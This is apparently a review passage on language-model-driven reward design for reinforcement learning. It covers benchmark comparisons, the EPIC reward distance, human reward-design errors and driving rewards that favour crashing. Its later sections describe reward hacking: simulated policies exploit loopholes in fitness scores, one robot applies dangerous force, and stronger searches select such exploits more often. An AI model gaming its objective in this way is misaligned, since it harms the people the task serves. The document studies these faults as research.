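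The main result for Hard comes from the best of the five searches, which reached 76 percent. The average over all five was between 29 and 35 percent, which is a better guide to what one new search would achieve. This variation also weakens the earlier comparison with searching for a reward alone. The reward-only search reached only 1 percent on Hard, but three of the five joint searches also did badly, so its low score may be due to chance. The same comparison on Medium is more convincing, because the reward-only search reached 19 percent and every joint search reached at least 87.

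*When LLM Reward Design Fails* estimates how much of the variation in results comes from which reward the language model writes and how much comes from the training seed. For each task, the researchers trained a policy with each of five generated rewards under each of five seeds, for a total of 25 runs.

| Task | Which reward the model wrote | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 96% | 0% | 4% |
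| KeyCorridor (find the way through a corridor) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (move a two-jointed arm to a target) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a reward works only with particular seeds. These estimates are rough, and even the 96 percent for DoorKey could plausibly be as low as 66 percent. But on a task like DoorKey, training many more policies with one reward would reveal almost nothing about how well the next search would do.

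Liu and colleagues ran three searches for each task and kept the best one. They then trained five new policies from scratch with the winning reward. This partly protects against luck because it corrects the winning reward's score, but it does not show how much the result of a single search varies.

### Equal budgets and simple alternatives

A method can also look good because it used more training. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward and revised it up to three times after short trial runs. On Hopper, this gave an average return of 525, compared with 453 for the standard reward. But the revisions used 1,600 training episodes in total, while the standard reward used only 1,000. With 1,600 episodes, the standard reward gave an average return of 882. On DoorKey, extra training could not explain the gain. Agents without an added reward succeeded only 4.7 percent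 of the time even with the extra training, while agents with revised rewards succeeded 97.6 percent of the time.

A simple alternative to revising a reward is to write several and keep the best. On DoorKey, a single unrevised reward led to 58 percent success. The best of three independently written rewards, using the same number of training episodes as the revisions, led to 92 percent. Making several attempts could therefore account for most of the improvement.

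The prompts for the revised rewards had also contained more advice about common mistakes. In a stricter test, the same researchers gave both versions the same advice and the same first reward, using three language models on two tasks. Revision changed the average success rate by −6 to +16 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

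### Keeping the test out of the search

A design can also overfit to the conditions in which the search tested it. Park and colleagues recommend using two sets of environments, one to guide the design and one to judge the result. For a robot that unloads dishwashers, some arrangements of dishes would belong to the first set and others to the second.

In their equations, however, the score in the test environments also guides the next revision, so after many rounds the formulation could become tailored to those environments too. A strict test would need a third set of environments, held out until the search is over. Trials on a real robot can serve this purpose if the search has not already used the robot to choose between policies.

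### One benchmark for 14 methods

Few studies meet all these conditions, partly because repeated searches take so much compute. The largest attempt is BIRD, a benchmark that researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic describe in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. BIRD expresses 14 published methods as combinations of settings in one program. Each setting controls one part of the loop, such as what information the language model receives, how long a policy trains or which rewards are kept. Methods with the same setting run the same code for that part, so small differences in implementation can't affect the comparison.

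The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and the Reward Design Agent.

| Collection | Tasks | Searches per method and task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm opens drawers, pushes objects and so on) | 10 | 10 |
| MuJoCo (simple robots run, swim, balance or reach) | 5 | 10 |
| Assistax (a robot arm helps a person, for example with eating) | 4 | 5 |
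| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 2 | 5 |

Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidate rewards, except CARD, which had one candidate per round and ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and all methods used the same learning algorithm on a given collection. The Reward Design Agent chose rewards by judging videos. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* chose them by success on Meta-World and by the return from the reference reward elsewhere, although the language model had no access to the reference reward's code.

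REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where the Reward Design Agent was ahead. The remaining methods were hard to rank because their margins of error overlapped and none consistently beat the others. Later rounds brought less improvement than early ones. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly change the weights.

### Which design choices helped

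The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices. They switched each one on in Eureka, CARD and the Reward Design Agent, wherever it applied, and ran five searches per case on nine tasks. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the original methods' scores on that task. For example, a gain of 8 points on a task with a standard deviation of 20 counts as 0.4.

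Only four choices clearly helped:

| Choice | What it does |
|---|---|
| Peak own-reward checkpoint | Judges a policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own candidate reward, not at the end |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the language model a summary of the results |
| Task success as the fitness score | Ranks candidates by how well their policies did the task |
| Four-turn history | Shows the language model four turns of its earlier exchanges with the search |

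The checkpoint choice makes sense because a policy can get worse late in training, so a search that evaluates only the final version may reject a good reward. It also requires no extra information, since the program already calculates the candidate reward. Using task success is less surprising, but it requires a reliable way to measure success.

The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. They included giving the language model the simulator's source code, adding tips on reward design, starting from an earlier policy, keeping 16 survivors and reporting each reward component separately. That separate reporting had clearly helped when Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4, so its value may depend on the model or the task.

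Nine tasks may be too few to reveal a modest gain, so a choice with an uncertain effect could still be useful. With 30 choices tested, one of the four successes could also be due to chance.

### Two methods built from simple choices

*A Bird's-Eye View* also tests whether simple choices work well together. Starting from the Reward Design Agent, its researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and built each wave of changes on a promising earlier version. The result, ERA-U, adds five choices:

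- The language model explains its design before writing the code.
- The search uses the peak own-reward checkpoint.
- The model that judges the videos gives a score on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees numbers from the simulator as well as images.
- The current best reward stays in place until another one beats it.

ERA-U has no access to the benchmark's score during a search. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the signal Eureka and REvolve use instead of the judge's rating. The researchers did not tune ERA-S separately.

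The researchers found some of their ideas unnecessary, including a check, similar to CARD's, that a reward function scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. They removed the check because it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than the Reward Design Agent's. Because ERA-U won a search over 24 configurations, this figure may be inflated by the same selection bias as a winning reward's score. The researchers therefore ranked all the methods on all 21 tasks, then again without the development tasks. Within each task, they compared every search by one method with every search by another and converted the wins and losses into Bradley–Terry ratings.

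ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in the full ranking. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded the four development tasks, and again when they excluded three more tasks used at some point during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of the Reward Design Agent. The order of ERA-U and REvolve is less certain, because the paper places ERA-U second overall but also describes it as better than every supervised method except REvolve.

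Some of the 14 remaining tasks may not be independent of the design process. Four of them (opening a window, closing a window, Hopper and Reacher) were in the study of 30 choices, and the clearest success in that study was the checkpoint choice that ERA-U and ERA-S use. The other ten tasks were in neither study.

Both ERA methods also start each new policy from the best earlier one, while REvolve and Eureka train every policy from scratch. Some of the ERA methods' lead may therefore come from skills carried over, not from better rewards. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the Reward Design Agent also starts from the best earlier policy and still ranked lower.

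### Many candidates at once, or many rounds

A search with 80 candidates can train all of them in one round, refine a single reward 80 times, or do something in between. The researchers tested several such arrangements with Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks. They also tried reducing the number of candidates per round from 40 to five over five rounds, and the reverse.

The arrangement of rounds made little difference. On average, the tapered schedule beat both ten rounds of eight and a single round of 80 by only 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Five rounds of 16 did slightly worse than the others. The single round did almost as well as the tapered schedule without giving the language model any feedback, which is similar to the finding that random architecture search can be hard to beat.

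Most of these tasks were easy enough that 80 attempts nearly always produced a good reward, which left little room for feedback to help. Feedback mattered more in the smaller test mentioned earlier, where spreading 16 candidates over several rounds helped on three of the ten tasks. The measure was also the best score any candidate reached at any point in training, so it includes some luck.

### Did the rewards become more like the human-written ones?

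The search might improve a reward by bringing it closer to the reference reward. The researchers tested this with the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure to compare two rewards without training any policies.

EPIC ignores two differences that leave the best policy unchanged: the scale of a reward and any potential-based terms. It does this in two steps. In the first, it converts each reward R to a standard form:

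C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the agent moves from state s to s′ by action a, and E is an average over random states S and S′ and random actions A. Suppose a designer has added the potential-based term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Then γR(s′, A, S′) contains −γΦ(s′) and −R(s, A, S′) contains +Φ(s), which cancel the two parts of the added term. The last expression removes what is left over, so the added term does not change the standard form.

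In the second step, EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent on the sample, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2. Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by ten does not change the distance.

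BIRD tested Eureka, CARD, the Reward Design Agent and the Gran Turismo search by measuring the distance between the reference reward and the best reward from each round. The measurements used 1,024 transitions from a policy that could already do the task.

| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from the searches | about 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The rewards were already fairly similar to the reference in the first round, and further rounds did not generally bring them closer. On Meta-World, the distance from the reference fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer on average. Rewards closer to the reference did not tend to score better either, since the correlation between distance and rank was close to zero.

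This fits the theory. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much worse the best policy for one can do under the other, if the sample covers the transitions those policies make. But a large distance doesn't imply a bad policy, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The theorem also concerns ideal policies, while the searches had to find rewards that PPO could learn from in a million steps.

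Later work has questioned how much even a small EPIC distance guarantees. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is sound, meaning that none can guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it can require the reward for an impossible move, such as an arm jumping across a table in one time step. A neural network trained on real movements may assign such a move a meaningless reward. The reward programs in BIRD are not trained on data, but impossible moves can still affect their distances.

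### Would the ranking hold elsewhere?

BIRD's tasks all involve simulated robots, so its results may not apply to power grids, traffic control or language models. The researchers also had to change some methods to give them equal budgets. Eureka had eight candidates per round instead of 16. REvolve had three populations instead of 13 and used a numerical score in place of people's choices.

Another limit is that Claude models wrote every reward and served as the judges. Comparisons in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* suggest that the choice of model could matter. On KeyCorridor, revision raised the average success rate by about 15 points with Claude Opus 5 and with DeepSeek V4 Pro but lowered it by about 6 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, although none of these differences was statistically clear.

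The benchmarks are also public, so Claude may have seen their code or descriptions of their rewards during training. The small EPIC distances in the first round are consistent with this, but a model that had not seen the rewards could produce similar ones by understanding the tasks. New tasks with unpublished rewards would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another comparison with equal budgets ranked the methods very differently. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) gave each method 128 candidates on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, with MiniMax-M2.7 writing the rewards. Of the methods that also appear in BIRD, Eureka had the highest average success rate at 79 percent, followed by RF-Agent at 71, REvolve at 66 and R* at 64. Their own method, in which an agent reads the full record of past attempts and decides what to try next, reached 92 percent. These are the best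 scores found during each search, so selection bias may have raised all of them. The tasks, language model and number of candidates all differed from BIRD's, and the two studies would lead a reader to choose different methods.

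## Do the winning designs produce the behaviour that was intended?

A policy can get the highest score in a search and still behave in a way nobody wanted, like the humanoid that threw its package. Engineers who design rewards by hand also get unwanted behaviour, and studies of their mistakes suggest which ones an automated search will repeat.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 other people designing rewards. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water, with episodes of 200 steps. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings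 and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. An agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

A reward for not being hungry would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97 percent of the participants added other rewards. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each of the 30 submitted rewards. This policy was also the best one for the task under 25 of the rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards (53 percent) therefore failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

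One participant set the reward to −1 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry and 1 when it was neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, although the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes to the food earns −1 per step on the walk back to the water. Most participants (83 percent) ranked the conditions this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

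Participants tried about four rewards each. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with all of them, using standard versions of PPO, DDQN and A2C. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68 percent) had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. One person tried a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes of DDQN but submitted one that produced 1,031.

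Booth and colleagues call this overfitting because they think the participants had tuned their rewards to one algorithm and its settings. But their test is loose, because four rewards and three algorithms give a rejected reward several chances to win, and the test also counts people who simply chose badly.

Booth and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a larger experiment without participants. They ranked many reward functions by how well agents learned from them, changed one thing about the training, and ranked them again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

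| Change in training | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

The best rewards for one set-up were therefore a poor guide to the best rewards for another. Some of this is probably noise, since rewards of similar quality can swap ranks by chance. In the most striking example, one reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Part of that gap was due to chance. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

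### Driving rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. All eight research groups that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.

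Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return.

They applied this check to a reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress in metres, Δv the change in speed in kilometres per hour and Δc the damage from collisions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are changes in the share of the car that is on the pavement or in the opposite lane. Suppose the route is 1 kilometre long, and the car crashes halfway at 60 kilometres per hour, in the opposite lane and with total damage. Its return is

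500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501

The parked car gets 0. The reward includes a penalty for damage, but destroying the car lowers the reward only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Nine of the ten rewards could be used to compare the crash with staying parked, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

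The other two passed, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash they would tolerate. One was for crossing a junction. It gives about 0.8 for a successful trip, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying parked. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A car that crashed on slightly fewer than one trip in six would therefore do better than a parked one. The stricter of the two rewards would still accept a crash about every kilometre. That is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

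These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and routes, but small changes to those assumptions would not close a gap of 501 to 0. Designers may also choose a small penalty on purpose, because an agent that drives badly can learn from a large one never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

### Does automation repeat these faults?

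Booth and colleagues' warning about overfitting applies to automated search because it too is trial and error, and it usually tests every candidate with the same learning algorithm. They add that searches that fix the reward first and then tune the network, such as Chiang and colleagues', may do worse than a search over both together.

Automation removes some of the mistakes. A search with a separate fitness score would reject the reward that favours endless drinking, because an agent that never eats scores zero. The search program must also contain the whole formulation, so publishing the program would fill the gaps that Knox and colleagues found in written descriptions.

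An engineer who tunes a reward by hand usually watches the resulting behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving rewards they examined, such as a car circling to collect points, and suspect that the designers had noticed and removed them. An automated search that compares designs only by a numerical score lacks this check.

### What people saw in the videos

Two of the researchers behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* watched 257 clips of policies from their benchmark's searches, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

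| Collection | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person, the human ratings were higher than the benchmark scores. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scores were higher. Its reference reward scores posture and forward speed, and the raters did not consider the resulting movements to be walking or crawling.

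Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, so a high score did not guarantee natural movement. These results don't show that higher scores made the movements stranger, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench were the lowest possible.

The researchers also wrote two policies by hand to check whether reinforcement learning was causing the strange movements. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the problem is the reference reward.

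The most dangerous example comes from Assistax. A robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which represents human preferences.

Such cases were a minority of the successes. Of 75 clips that the raters scored highly for completion, 11 scored very low for naturalness. The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. On the few clips that both rated, they also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83).

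### Three faults and the effect of a better search

These examples involve three different faults, and a better search does not affect them all in the same way.

| Fault | Example | Effect of a better search |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward misleads the agent | Endless drinking earns the most reward | Reduces the harm, because these policies get low fitness scores |
| The fitness score has a loophole | Hopping backwards scores as well as walking | Makes it worse |
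| The judge cannot see what matters | A video does not show how hard a robot presses | Makes it worse if the judge picks the winner |

A search that tries more candidates is more likely to select one that exploits a loophole in the fitness score. Suppose one candidate in 50 leads to a policy that exploits the loophole and outscores every policy that doesn't. The search will select such a candidate whenever it tries one, and the chance of trying at least one is 28 percent with 16 candidates and 80 percent with 80. Repeating the training with more seeds would not help, because the policy's high score isn't due to luck.

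*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, describes the same mechanism within training, where powerful policies move towards situations in which the proxy, the measure that stands in for the real goal, is no longer accurate. *A Bird's-Eye View* predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The study did not test this prediction.

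A judge with a poor view causes a similar problem, because the search keeps whatever looks good on video. The judge may also become less useful as policies improve. On low-scoring clips, Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters' were. On high-scoring clips, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the humans. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the difference, although the humans' ratings were compared with the same benchmark.

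### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally. This evidence is good in the situations the designer had in mind when writing the reward, and weak elsewhere.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of grass or dirt that a robot crosses. The designer writes the weights w̃, and the agent estimates how likely it is that the designer really meant some other weights w:

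P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. φ̃ lists the average features of the agent's behaviour when it follows the written reward in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if the designer meant w. β is larger for a more careful designer. Z(w) adjusts for how well the designer's other possible rewards would have done.

Suppose a robot trains on a map that contains only grass, dirt and a target, and later meets lava. Because the robot crossed no lava in training, the weight on lava has no effect on w·φ̃, so a weight of −10 fits the evidence as well as 0 or 10.

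The agent then has to act cautiously given this uncertainty. Suppose a short route crosses one square of lava and is worth 1 plus the unknown weight, while a detour is worth 0.6. If the three weights are equally likely, the short route is worth 1 on average, so an agent that maximises the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the route with the best worst case. The short route could be worth −9, so the agent takes the detour.

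In their grid-world tests, agents that reasoned in this way entered lava less often than agents that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the agent had no direct label for lava, only 50 raw numbers describing each square. Both kinds of agent did worse when they used labels from a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal agents. The cautious agents had a harder time inferring the intended reward, because the behaviour they had to explain was planned from the classifier's labels and no longer depended on the raw numbers in a simple way.

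Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the basic idea, since many of the rewards their experts designed were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But the method has been demonstrated only in small worlds with simple rewards, and it requires the agent to solve a planning problem many times. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss unexpected opportunities.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour during training, so it suits a reward found by search that is then used in new conditions. It would not correct the HumanoidBench policies, which already behaved wrongly in training.

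### Adding terms for force and smoothness

A more direct remedy is to penalise the unwanted behaviour. Knox and colleagues recommend checking whether a reward omits relevant attributes, because a driving reward that omits passenger comfort does not discourage sudden acceleration. The best evidence that such penalties help when a reward is found by search comes from DrEureka. When the physics was not varied in training, the real Unitree Go1 robot walked only if the prompt used to generate the reward included an instruction to behave safely.

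Including a term for a behaviour is not enough to control it. The Assistax reference reward has terms for contact force, but the scratching robot still scored well while pressing dangerously hard. The CARLA reward penalises damage, but the penalty is far too small to matter. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that each extra shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit.

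If the designer puts the force penalty only in the training reward, a search may drop it in favour of a reward with a higher fitness score. Putting the penalty in the fitness score as well would make the search select for gentle behaviour.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes using constraints to specify behaviour more directly. With a constraint, a designer could require a robot to stay below a certain force without deciding how many points to deduct for a violation. This avoids a badly chosen penalty weight, but the designer still has to think of the constraint and be able to measure the force.

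### Reviewing videos and reading code

People who watch videos can catch faults that nobody thought to measure. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes two problems found while preparing the study. A model had been rating clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. The researchers corrected the views and remade the clips. People were confident and almost unanimous that the humanoids moved unnaturally, so a short review would probably catch failures this obvious.

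The Assistax ratings show the limits of this approach. People cannot see force in a video any better than a model can, so they also need the measurements. Asking people to recheck only their low-confidence ratings might not help much, because these were about as close to the benchmark score as medium-confidence ratings, although the differences were too uncertain to support a firm rule.

People can read reward programs, which is an advantage over rewards stored in a neural network. Knox and colleagues found the faults in the driving rewards by calculating returns from the formulas, without training any policies. A search could run the same comparison between a crash and a parked car on every candidate reward before training.

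Reading a reward function is much less reliable than calculating its consequences. More than half of Booth and colleagues' participants submitted a reward that did not describe the task, even though it consisted of only four numbers they had chosen themselves. Reward programs written by language models are longer, and the models' explanations of them can be wrong. For example, GPT-4 wrote what it described as a penalty for fast spinning, but the penalty almost disappeared at high speeds.

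Language models face a similar difficulty when they revise a reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which studies teams of cooperating agents, points out that earlier searches show the model how training went but leave it to infer which incentive caused a failure. Its method also gives the model measurements of which actions the reward favours and how much each agent contributes to the team's result.
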